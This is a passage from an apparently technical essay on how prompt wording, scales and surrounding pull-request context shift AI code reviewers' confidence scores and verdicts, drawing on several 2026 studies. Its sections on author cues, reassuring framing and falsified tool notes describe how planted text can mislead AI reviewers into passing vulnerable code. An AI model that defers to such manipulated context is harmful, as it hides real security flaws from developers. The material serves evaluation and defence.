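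The two scores have separate cutoffs, 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity. A rule that scores below either cutoff goes back for revision with the judge's reasoning. A rule can pass both cutoffs with an overall score of only 0.35.

Garg and colleagues tested the overall score on 100 generated rules, using the address check as the measure of correctness. The AUROC was 0.75 and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17. With 100 rules, the AUROC is uncertain by at least about 0.10 either way.

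The judge differed from the original self-rating in several ways, including the separate call and the written reasoning, so its better score can't all be due to the questions. But the developers compared different questions for the judge. Asking about problems with the rule gave a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than asking whether the rule was correct. General questions about confidence produced poorly calibrated scores. General questions about false positives and false negatives produced a worse ranking of the rules than the specific questions drawn from discussions of what human reviewers look for.

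A scorer for code review could use the same approach. For the finding about the memory leak in the login code, "How likely is this finding to be correct?" could become "How likely is it that another function clears this data?" The second question is about a possible fault in the finding. Asking a model to look for faults in the code is a different request and can produce new false findings.

In a trial on 50 vulnerabilities, Garg and colleagues ran RuleForge once with only the invented requests as a check and once with the judge added. Both runs produced the same number of rules that correctly caught attacks, but the run with the judge produced 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. A score from a well-worded question can therefore be useful even with an ECE of 0.17. The second run used both the score as a filter and the judge's written criticism, so the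 trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

Claude models both wrote and judged the rules, so the judge may have favoured rules written by models in its own family. The developers compared the judge's reasoning on nine rules with that of human experts. The reasoning matched on six, but on the other three the judge was too confident and missed limitations the experts found. Nine rules are too few to estimate how often this happens.

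### A question and its opposite

RuleForge's subtraction assumes that a 10% chance of a fault means a 90% chance of no fault. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, but a model's answers may not if it is asked about each one separately.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this on 160 items, each with three possible labels. Most were pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether the second followed from the first. The rest were medical research questions. For every label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

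The probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, missed this total by 0.293 on average when the researchers read them from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated them. Those from Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.064, which was still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain.

Qwen's token probabilities were also biased towards "no". The probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to only about 0.74 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model rejected both. Suppose a scorer with this bias gives a 10% chance that a finding is wrong. Subtracting that from 100% gives a score of 90, but asking directly whether the finding is right would give about 64 if the pair has the average shortfall. With a cutoff of 80, the form of the question would determine whether the developer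 sees the finding. Qwen's stated probabilities erred the other way, adding up to about 1.05, so no single correction would work for both types of probability.

The wording of the question also changes yes-or-no verdicts. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put opposite questions to 14 models, for example whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The tasks covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and responses that might help someone do harm. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory verdicts least often, in 5.7% of cases, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B most often, in 66%. Larger models were usually more consistent, but even GPT-5 gave contradictory verdicts on 10.7% of the potentially harmful responses. Llama models tended to answer "yes" and OpenAI's models "no", although all but one of the 14 models were within four percentage points of the average.

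Consistent answers can still be wrong. *FramingQA* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to classify a legal question that belonged under "courts". The model answered "yes" both when asked whether the question was about courts and when asked to confirm that it was not. It contradicted itself in the same way on the wrong category, "consumer". When the questions about "courts" also gave a reason for that category, the contradictions disappeared. But one of the reasons, that the user was unhappy about a store that had closed, was wrong, and the model accepted it under both wordings. Review findings usually come with a reason too, so a scorer that supports a finding under two opposite wordings may still have missed that the reason is wrong.

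### The same answer after different text

Wording can change even the scores that software computes from token probabilities. The model doesn't have to interpret a question about confidence to produce these scores, but each token's probability still depends on all the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. Each model wrote an answer and stated its confidence in it. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and recomputed the token score, which was the length-corrected product of the answer's token probabilities.

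| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| The prompt that had produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The second prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was right. With this full prompt before the answer, the mean score was almost five times as high. AUROC also rose, which means that the order of the answers changed, and simple rescaling can't do that. The average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the full prompt. ECE hardly changed because the average error happened to be the same size in both cases, so ECE alone would not have shown the effect.

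Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so on average it did better than the token score after the bare question and worse than the token score after the full prompt. Which method was better clearly changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE. A team that compares two scoring methods under one prompt could easily pick the worse method for a different prompt.

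Kim and Kang also changed the text in steps to find out which part mattered. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's made little difference. An instruction to give only a short answer had a much larger effect, even though it didn't mention confidence. It was enough to raise the token score's AUROC slightly above that of stated confidence.

With the full prompt, the average token score was also 0.187 higher for answers the model had written under that prompt than for answers it had written under a different one. With the bare question, the difference was only 0.008. A cutoff that a team sets using a reviewer's own findings may therefore be too strict for findings from another tool.

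Wording affected stated confidence too. In another test, the researchers supplied the answers themselves. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models' stated confidence was 11.4 percentage points higher for the standard form of the right answer than for an accepted alternative. Across all the question sets, it was only 5.6 points higher for the right answer than for a plausible wrong one from another model. In 22% of those pairs, the wrong answer got the higher score. The standard form was closer to how the models normally write the answer, so familiarity may explain some of its advantage. If the same applies to code review, a false finding written in the scorer's usual style could outscore a true one worded unusually.

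All of these answers were short facts. The change in token scores also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but the study didn't cover commercial models or models that reason before they answer.

### Rewording compared with a change of meaning

Xia and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that most confidence scores are fairly robust to changes in the prompt. They measured three properties that calibration and AUROC leave out:

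- **Robustness:** the score stays the same when the instruction changes but the answer doesn't.
- **Stability:** answers that mean the same thing get the same score.
- **Sensitivity:** answers that mean different things get different scores.

Robustness was tested with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores that equivalent answers received, averaged over the questions. Stability is calculated the same way, but from answers that the model produced with a single prompt. Sensitivity is how much further apart the scores were for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. All three can be calculated without knowing which answers are right.

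The table gives results for PopQA, a set of factual questions, averaged over 11 models. The last row shows the simulated scorer described earlier, which scores each answer by the question's difficulty alone.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
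| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulated scorer | not measured | 1.00 | 0.00 |

High stability is not enough, because the simulated scorer is perfectly stable only because it gives every answer to a question the same score. Stated confidence came close to this behaviour, with scores differing by only about seven points more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers.

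Token probability and P(True) have better sensitivity, but it is still modest. In the simulation, a scorer that gave each answer a 0 or a 1 at random, according to the question's difficulty, reached a sensitivity of 0.18. Its stability was only 0.72, so sensitivity and stability need to be read together. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods are more sensitive when they use information from the answer itself, especially from its end.

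The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. All ten instructions that Xia and colleagues used required a short answer with no explanation. In Kim and Kang's experiments, adding or removing that requirement caused most of the shift. With the requirement in place, switching to the full confidence prompt changed the comparison much less. Swapping synonyms in a scoring prompt is therefore probably fairly safe, but adding or removing an instruction may not be.

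Even at a robustness of 0.95, scores typically vary by about five points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is enough to move a finding from 82 to 77 and below a cutoff of, say, 80. A model that nearly always answers 95 will also look very robust, because its score hardly responds to anything.

### The response scale

The scale for the score is also part of the question. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, and 85% of the answers with that score were right.

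The researchers then changed the scale and measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, relative to the model's ability at the task. A score of 1 means confidence captures all the available information, and 0 means it captures none. Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, though the gains were small. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave worse results. The 0 to 20 scale may work better because its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five between 0 and 100, which models already prefer.

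Raising the bottom of the scale did more damage. When the range was 60 to 100, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and every other model got worse too. The scores clustered even closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range. A team that asks for scores between 60 and 100 to get finer distinctions among its best findings would probably get coarser ones. Unusual ranges also led to invalid scores. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of the scores from Qwen3-30B were clearly outside the range.

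Ratings seem to be especially sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 AI judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in phrasing. Rewording changed verdicts in all four tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as large as in the next most affected task. It was still the largest when the researchers grouped the five ratings into two categories, so the number of options can't be the only cause.

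Words such as "likely" avoid the false precision of a number, but people and models may assign them different probabilities. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models on average assigned "possible" a probability of about 51%, while people assigned it about 37%. A developer who sees "possible bug" may therefore think the bug is less likely than the model estimated.

### Phrases in the reasoning

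If a scorer writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning becomes part of the text that affects the score. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases associated with high or low confidence. They collected the reasoning of seven models on multiple-choice questions, measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, and used a regression to estimate how this probability varied with the phrases in the reasoning.

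Words that a person would read as doubt, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", were associated with higher confidence, as were phrases about looking through the options. Phrases about checking for a mistake were associated with lower confidence. A developer who sees a lot of hedging in a scorer's reasoning therefore can't assume that the score is cautious.

The researchers tested whether the phrases cause the confidence by telling the models to avoid the five phrases that raised confidence most. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. For Phi-4 mini, a small Microsoft model, ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 and AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711, while accuracy barely changed. For Qwen 2.5, accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, so the instruction changed the answers as well as the confidence.

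The opposite experiment makes the causal claim doubtful. When the researchers encouraged the models to use the same phrases, ECE also fell in five of the seven. Phi-4 mini's accuracy dropped to 24.5% with an ECE of 0.132, so its average confidence can't have been above 38%, down from what was probably more than 90%. If the phrases themselves raised confidence, encouraging them should not have had this effect. The added instructions probably disrupted the reasoning in other ways. Banning phrases is therefore a poor remedy for overconfidence, but the experiment shows how far one extra instruction can move both the answers and the scores.

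### A rescoring test

To measure how much wording affects its own reviewer's scores, a team can save a set of candidate findings, including those below the cutoff, along with the code the scorer sees. It can then write a few versions of the scoring request that ask for the same judgement, score every finding twice with each version, and count the findings that change sides of the cutoff.

The repeats are necessary because a scorer can give different results for an identical prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore subtract a judge's agreement across repeats of the same prompt from its agreement across wordings. Suppose a team scores 200 findings. When the team repeats the original request, 10 findings (5%) cross the cutoff, and when it rewords the request, 34 (17%) do. The wording then accounts for about 12 percentage points, or 24 findings.

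This subtraction fails if the scorer is very noisy. If its answers already vary at random when the same question is repeated, rewording can't reduce agreement much further, so it looks harmless. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge's repeated answers agree less than 90% of the time. They saw the problem with a judge that ran inside an agent system, where the apparent effect of wording shrank because the judge had become less consistent. Many review scorers are agents, so a team should first check how often repeated answers agree.

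Counting the findings that cross the cutoff is more informative than averaging the change in score. If a new wording lowers 40 of the 200 scores from 80 to 75, the average falls by only one point, but a cutoff of 80 hides all 40 findings. Such jumps are likely when scores cluster on a few round numbers.

A higher score should mean the same thing in every version of the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its instructions had reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement. A team that wants to try asking about faults, as RuleForge does, can subtract the score from 100 and report that comparison separately. If some of the findings have reliable labels, the AUROC for each version shows which one ranks them best. The team should then set the cutoff using that exact prompt.

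A separate test is needed to check whether the scorer responds to the content of a finding. The team can take findings it knows are real and edit them so that they become false. For example, it could change the memory-leak finding to name a variable that the program does clear, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. A useful score should drop sharply after such an edit. If the score changes less than it did when the team reworded the request, the cutoff is selecting findings largely by wording, and changing the cutoff won't fix that.

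## How surrounding context changes findings

Along with the request for a score, a review tool usually gives the model the pull request's title and description, the author's name, the commit messages and the results of other tools. Some of this text is useful, since a description can explain what a change is for. But whether the login code clears its temporary data depends on the code, not on who wrote it or what an earlier scan reported.

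In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text surrounding code changes a model's verdict when the code stays the same. They describe PR-Agent, an open-source reviewer that puts the contributor's title, branch name and description in the same message as the code. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, also includes commit messages and scanner verdicts.

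### Identical code, different cues

The researchers took 435 C and C++ functions with a known security vulnerability, along with a safe counterpart of each. They added 2,212 vulnerable samples in Python and Java. Eight models classified each piece of code as safe or vulnerable. Only the text before the code varied, and it contained one of three kinds of cue, each in two versions.

| Cue | Reassuring form | Alarming form |
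|---|---|---|
| Author, security | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author, efficiency | A long-time contributor known for making the code faster | A first-time contributor with a rejected, inefficient patch elsewhere |
| Framing, consequences | Recognising safe code avoids delays (gain) | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach (loss) |
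| Framing, task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify possible violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier result, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |
| Earlier result, implicit | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass them |

For each cue, Shahriar and colleagues subtracted recall under the reassuring form from recall under the alarming form, so a positive gap means the model caught more vulnerabilities after the alarming text. They did the same for the false positive rate. The next table gives both gaps, in percentage points, for the C and C++ functions and the first version of each cue.

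| Model | Framing: recall / false positives | Author: recall / false positives | Earlier result: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | +21.48 / +21.69 | −4.37 / −5.81 | −9.28 / −10.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.59 / +18.66 | −0.73 / −1.61 | +28.05 / +32.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.89 / +20.6 | +3.75 / +3.42 | +4.25 / +5.33 |
| Llama 3.3 | +34.95 / +36.75 | +17.60 / +18.39 | +40.92 / +44.60 |
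| Mistral Small 3 | +29.68 / +27.27 | +23.53 / +25.06 | −9.44 / −13.51 |

Over all models, languages and versions of the cues, 133 of the 144 recall gaps were statistically significant. Repeated runs gave similar results.

Framing was the most consistent cue and shifted all eight models in the expected direction. Of the two statements about consequences, the reassuring one produced nearly all of the effect. It lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about breaches hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that a request to find vulnerabilities already implies the danger of missing one, whereas the harm from delays is new information. A team could easily include a similar reassuring sentence in its reviewer's instructions, because false alarms do waste developers' time.

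Compared with the neutral prompt, asking for violations raised recall by 16 points, and asking whether the code complied lowered it by less than four points.

### Author cues that reverse or cancel out

All five open models caught more vulnerabilities when the code was attributed to a junior developer than to a security engineer. Most of the gap came from lower detection when the engineer was named. Mistral found 82% of the vulnerabilities with no author named, 88% with the junior developer and 64% with the security engineer. Even an author's record on efficiency, which has no bearing on security, changed Llama 3.3's recall by 46 points.

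The security cue had the opposite effect on GPT 5.2, which flagged 23 vulnerable functions only when the author was the expert and five only when the author was the junior developer. The efficiency cue changed its findings about equally in both directions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall differed by less than one point between code attributed to a junior developer and the same code attributed to an expert. But it flagged 12 vulnerable functions only under the junior developer's name and 15 only under the expert's. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. Some of those 27 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models' outputs were not fully repeatable. Either way, a team that compares only the totals could miss changes to individual findings.

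Human reviewers also respond to an author's rank. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. They rated code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label named a junior author, but that label had no measurable effect on how many comments they left. A label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, in a group where almost everyone used AI to write code.

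Earlier analysis results had the least predictable effect on the models. An earlier analysis marked "vulnerable" made Claude flag far more functions than one marked "safe", but it made GPT 5.2 flag fewer. Mistral's recall gap changed sign with the wording, from −9 points when the prompt gave an explicit verdict to +22 points when it said only whether the code had passed its checks.

The effect also depended on the type of bug. Author cues changed recall by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that a reviewer can find only by following the program's state, such as a division by zero, and by an average of nine points for those with a recognisable pattern. Failures to release memory, like the leak in the login code, belong to the second group. Author cues changed recall for them by about nine points, but the two statements about consequences changed it by 32.5, so recall that changes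 little with one cue may change much more with another.

### Willingness and ability

The gaps in recall and false positives are nearly equal in almost every cell of the table. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue version, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point of false positives. The models flagged more code after an alarming cue but were no better at telling vulnerable code from sound code.

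Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two things. It assumes that a judge weighs the evidence in each case and answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence for real and false cases lies, and the criterion is where the judge sets the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

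$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

*H* is the recall and *FA* is the false positive rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* is zero for a judge that flags sound and vulnerable code equally often. The criterion *c* is positive if the judge tends not to flag code and negative if it tends to flag it.

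Models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues describe two small models that had to decide when to use a tool and had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

Applying the formulas to the rates that Shahriar and colleagues report for the gain and loss statements gives these results:

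| Model and statement | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, gain | 69.1% | 67.1% | 50.7% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| GPT 5.2, loss | 90.5% | 88.7% | 50.4% | 0.10 | −1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, gain | 53.5% | 48.6% | 52.4% | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, loss | 67.1% | 67.3% | 49.9% | −0.01 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.3, gain | 10.6% | 6.9% | 60.5% | 0.23 | 1.37 |
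| Llama 3.3, loss | 45.5% | 43.7% | 51.2% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The criterion changes a lot, but sensitivity (*d′*) stays close to zero. With 435 functions of each kind, each *d′* value is uncertain by about ±0.2, so the small differences between them mean little.

Half of the functions in the test were vulnerable, so a model that flags the same share of vulnerable and sound functions has a precision of about 50%, whether it flags 10% of them or 90%. This explains why precision stayed nearly flat for most models and cues. The test was hard because each sound function was the counterpart of a vulnerable one, and the models could barely tell the two apart.

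For a reviewer with better sensitivity, the same kind of shift would change precision. Suppose *d′* is 2, *c* is 0, and half the code is vulnerable. The reviewer then catches 84% of the vulnerabilities with a precision of 84%. If a reassuring description raises *c* to 1, precision rises to 96% but recall drops to 50%. Developers would see fewer false comments and might conclude that the reviewer improved, because they wouldn't see the bugs it no longer reports.

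Some of the extra recall from alarming cues is also spurious. GPT 5.2 judged nine vulnerable functions safe when no author was named and when the junior developer was named, but flagged them when the expert was named. Its explanation described the actual vulnerability in two cases, was partly right in two, and was wrong in five. In one case it missed a check that would crash the program on duplicate names and reported a nonexistent memory problem instead. All nine count as correct because the test scores the verdict on the whole function, but a developer who received the memory finding would call it false.

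### When context is evidence

Moving the criterion can be justified. If junior developers at a company did write more vulnerable code, an ideal reviewer would need less evidence to flag their work. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a model using the cue sensibly would inspect the code more closely, which should not produce more false positives on sound code. Their reply is a reason to doubt that the cues made the models more careful, but it doesn't rule out a reasonable adjustment for a higher rate of bugs, which would also raise false positives.

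A model could still adjust by too much. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and told them how common each kind was. The stated rate determines how far the odds of each answer should move. Most post-trained models moved them too far, while the base models moved them too little. The task did not involve code. The cues in the review study also gave no rates, so nobody can calculate how large a correct adjustment would have been in that study.

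The criterion also varies between models. Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on simple questions about whether an action would help, such as running a humidifier in a dry room. Of two Mistral Small releases with the same number of parameters, one was too reluctant to say "yes" and the other too ready. A reviewer that reports fewer findings after a model update may simply have a stricter criterion.

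### Specific claims from a tool

If a tool reports that line 12 checks an array index, a model can verify that against the code, whereas an author's job title gives it nothing to verify. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied verifiable claims like this using 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors.

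Their own analysis program examined each function and listed its risky operations. For each operation, it noted the checks that protect it and the protections that are missing. Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes:

- **False assurance:** a note on a vulnerable function claims that the missing check exists. One such note placed a check on a line that only returned an error code.
- **False alarm:** a note on a repaired function claims that a protection is missing although the code contains it.

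A model could refute most of these claims by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the verdicts with those the same model gave when it had true notes about the same operations, which separates the effect of the notes' truth from the effect of having notes at all.

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. In a later test of seven other models, they significantly lowered detection in four, by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and by 13 or 14 for two versions of Qwen3.7. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy in clearing repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

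The models' written answers suggest a reason. After a false alarm, the models typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note, but after a false assurance, they more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other operations. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms and 28% of its answers to false assurances. One older Qwen model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it in that set of functions, but they lowered its detection by 11 points in a later set.

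Establishing that a check is missing could simply be harder than finding one that exists. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat only the claims and the code and asked it to check each claim. The model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect both kinds when asked. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 functions and every false assurance in 36.

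These results suggest that context does more than change a model's willingness to flag code. If that were its only effect, false assurances and false alarms should move verdicts towards their claims by similar amounts. In the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 points, but false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by six. Measured as movement towards each claim, the average difference was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. Liu and Gao had fixed this hypothesis and the analysis before running those models.

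The two studies are compatible if models respond differently to checkable and uncheckable claims. A general cue changes how much evidence the model needs before it flags something, while a specific claim also affects where it looks. The studies' different instructions may also matter. Shahriar and colleagues told the models not to write out their thinking and limited explanations to ten words, whereas Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning with line numbers, which may have given their models more opportunity to catch false alarms.

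Liu and Gao's design also can't give a sensitivity and a criterion for each kind of false note. Calculating them requires testing each kind on both vulnerable and repaired functions, but the false assurances appeared only on vulnerable functions and the false alarms only on repaired ones. A model's starting point also limits the result. Kimi K2.6 called 79% of the functions vulnerable after true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much.

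GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all have successors, so the exact gaps in the earlier table describe older models. Liu and Gao's second group of models is more recent and includes a July 2026 version of Qwen3.7. Several of these newer models still deferred to false assurances. However, all seven ran with extended reasoning switched off and audited each function in isolation, whereas an agent could search the rest of the program.

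### Checking claims in a separate call

Telling a model to be sceptical didn't work reliably. When Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to treat the notes as unverified and quote the code before relying on them, detection under false assurances rose by 11 points, but the gain was not significant after correction for the number of methods tested. Rewriting each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set of functions, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

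Printing the cited line of code next to each note didn't help either, even though the line contradicted the false claim. Leaving out the assurances didn't change detection when the notes were false, and lowered it by ten points when they were true. Being told which checks are sound apparently helps a model find the operation that lacks one.

The most successful method moved the checking out of the audit:

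1. A separate call receives the function and the tool's claims, without being asked whether the function is vulnerable.
2. It quotes the code that decides each claim and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
3. The auditing call receives the confirmed and unclear claims, with the unclear ones marked, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

Liu and Gao chose this method on one set of functions and tested it once on 300 new pairs. For deepseek-chat, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and accuracy under true notes stayed the same. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by five points under true notes, but neither change was significant. The method is therefore promising for deepseek-chat but unproven for other models.

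In the earlier development tests, detection rose by 13 points when the auditor could see the refuted assurances, but by only six when they were deleted without comment. Seeing a list of refuted assurances may also make a model more likely to flag the function in general. Every function with a false assurance in this test was vulnerable, so extra flagging could only improve the result. A test with false assurances on sound functions would show whether the method also adds false findings.

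The checker was also biased against concerns, refuting 45% of the analysis program's true concerns but only 2% of its true assurances. A team that also used it to screen warnings could lose many real ones. In the login example, the checker would test a scanner's note that another function clears the stored data. If it finds no such function, the reviewer can still report the leak.

Shahriar and colleagues also suggest that a tool could leave out the pull request's description and commit message when it judges security, then use them when it judges whether the change does what the author intended, but they did not test this. The author's name and the branch name are easier to leave out because they contribute less to a review. Shahriar and colleagues' results also show that people can deliberately use surrounding text to mislead a reviewer, and that telling the model to ignore that text is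 not a dependable defence.

### From verdicts to confidence scores

Both studies measured verdicts. Shahriar and colleagues also asked each model for high, medium or low confidence, but reported results only for the verdicts. We can therefore only infer that the same cues would change confidence scores, though this is plausible for any scorer that reads the same text.

Under signal detection theory, a cue that changes only the criterion should raise or lower all the scores it affects without changing their order. This would make calibration worse but leave the AUROC unchanged among findings with the same cue. If the cue changes sensitivity, the order would change too.

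A pure shift can still do damage when only some pull requests contain the cue. Suppose that half of each group in the earlier example of 400 hypothetical findings comes from pull requests with a reassuring description, which lowers their scores by ten points. Then 40 findings, 22 of them real, drop from 85 to 75 and miss the cutoff of 80. Recall falls from 71% to 59%, while precision rises slightly, from 64% to 66%, so a team that tracked only the precision of its posted comments would see nothing wrong. The order of findings within each pull request is unchanged, but a real finding from a pull request with the description can now rank below a false finding from one without it.

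Scores may not shift this neatly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and predicted that it would change the criterion but not sensitivity. In three small models, raising the temperature changed both, and the AUROC of the token-probability score rose by 0.07 to 0.15 even though the models answered fewer questions correctly.

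Added context can also affect an answer's token probability and the model's stated confidence differently, so a team can't assume the two will move together. For 172 of 200 trivia questions in *Not One Belief* (2026), a follow-up message raised the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to an answer without raising the confidence it stated. Stated confidence fell for 51 of those 172 questions. Other models showed different patterns.

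The most direct evidence on stated confidence comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) collected Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on a set of maths problems and cut off the last 64 tokens. They then had the model rate its confidence in the partial solution by choosing from ten phrases. The problem and the reasoning stayed the same, but in some cases they put irrelevant text before the problem, mostly passages from Shakespeare's plays.

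The table shows how often the model chose the highest rating, "almost certain". The rows group the reasoning by the conditions under which the model originally wrote it.

| Original conditions | No added text | 128 added tokens | 16,000 added tokens | After an unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
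| After an unrelated exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Adding 16,000 tokens of text unrelated to the problem to the rating prompt more than doubled the share of top ratings for reasoning that the model had written after long passages of such text. The model usually ignored these passages in its reasoning or briefly dismissed them as irrelevant. The effect also appeared when the researchers cut the reasoning in half.

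The size of the change depends on the scale. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model nearly always answered 98 or 99, and the added text mainly turned 98s into 99s. That difference would not affect a rule with a cutoff of 80, but it would affect one that acts only on "almost certain". They did not compare the ratings with the correctness of the solutions, so the higher confidence was not necessarily less accurate. The experiment does show that the rating depended on more than the reasoning it was supposed to assess.

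Irrelevant text also made models check their work less. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B continue from the shortened reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the added text, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote about a quarter less reasoning after long irrelevant text, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 85%. After an unrelated exchange, it wrote less than a third as much and got 81% right.

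These were competition-style problems, and the confidence experiment used a single model, so the figures may not apply to code review. But the situation they imitate is common in review, where an agent that has worked through a dozen files judges the next finding with their contents and its earlier tool results still in its context. A scorer that starts with only the finding and the relevant code avoids most of that material. If a team lets the scorer read more, it should set the cutoff using pull requests with realistic amounts of surrounding text, because scores from short test cases may be lower than those from long reviews.

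## Choosing a threshold and correcting the score

Two teams can use the same reviewer and need different cutoffs, because mistakes harm them to different degrees. The right cutoff also depends on how likely a finding is to be correct, which the raw score usually overstates. A team therefore has to decide how harmful its mistakes are and find out which scores correspond to the probability it needs.

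### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Suppose a false comment costs *F*, mostly in developers' time, and a real problem that the reviewer doesn't report costs *L*. If a finding has probability *p* of being real, posting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and hiding it has an expected cost of *pL*. Posting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for classifiers in general. This form assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a team doesn't have to estimate either one in money.

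The table applies the rule to the earlier example of 400 hypothetical findings, in which 70% of the findings scored 95 were real, as were 55% of those scored 85, 40% of those scored 65 and 12% of those scored 25. It also shows the results if the team treats the raw scores as probabilities. Total losses are in units where the less serious kind of mistake counts as 1.

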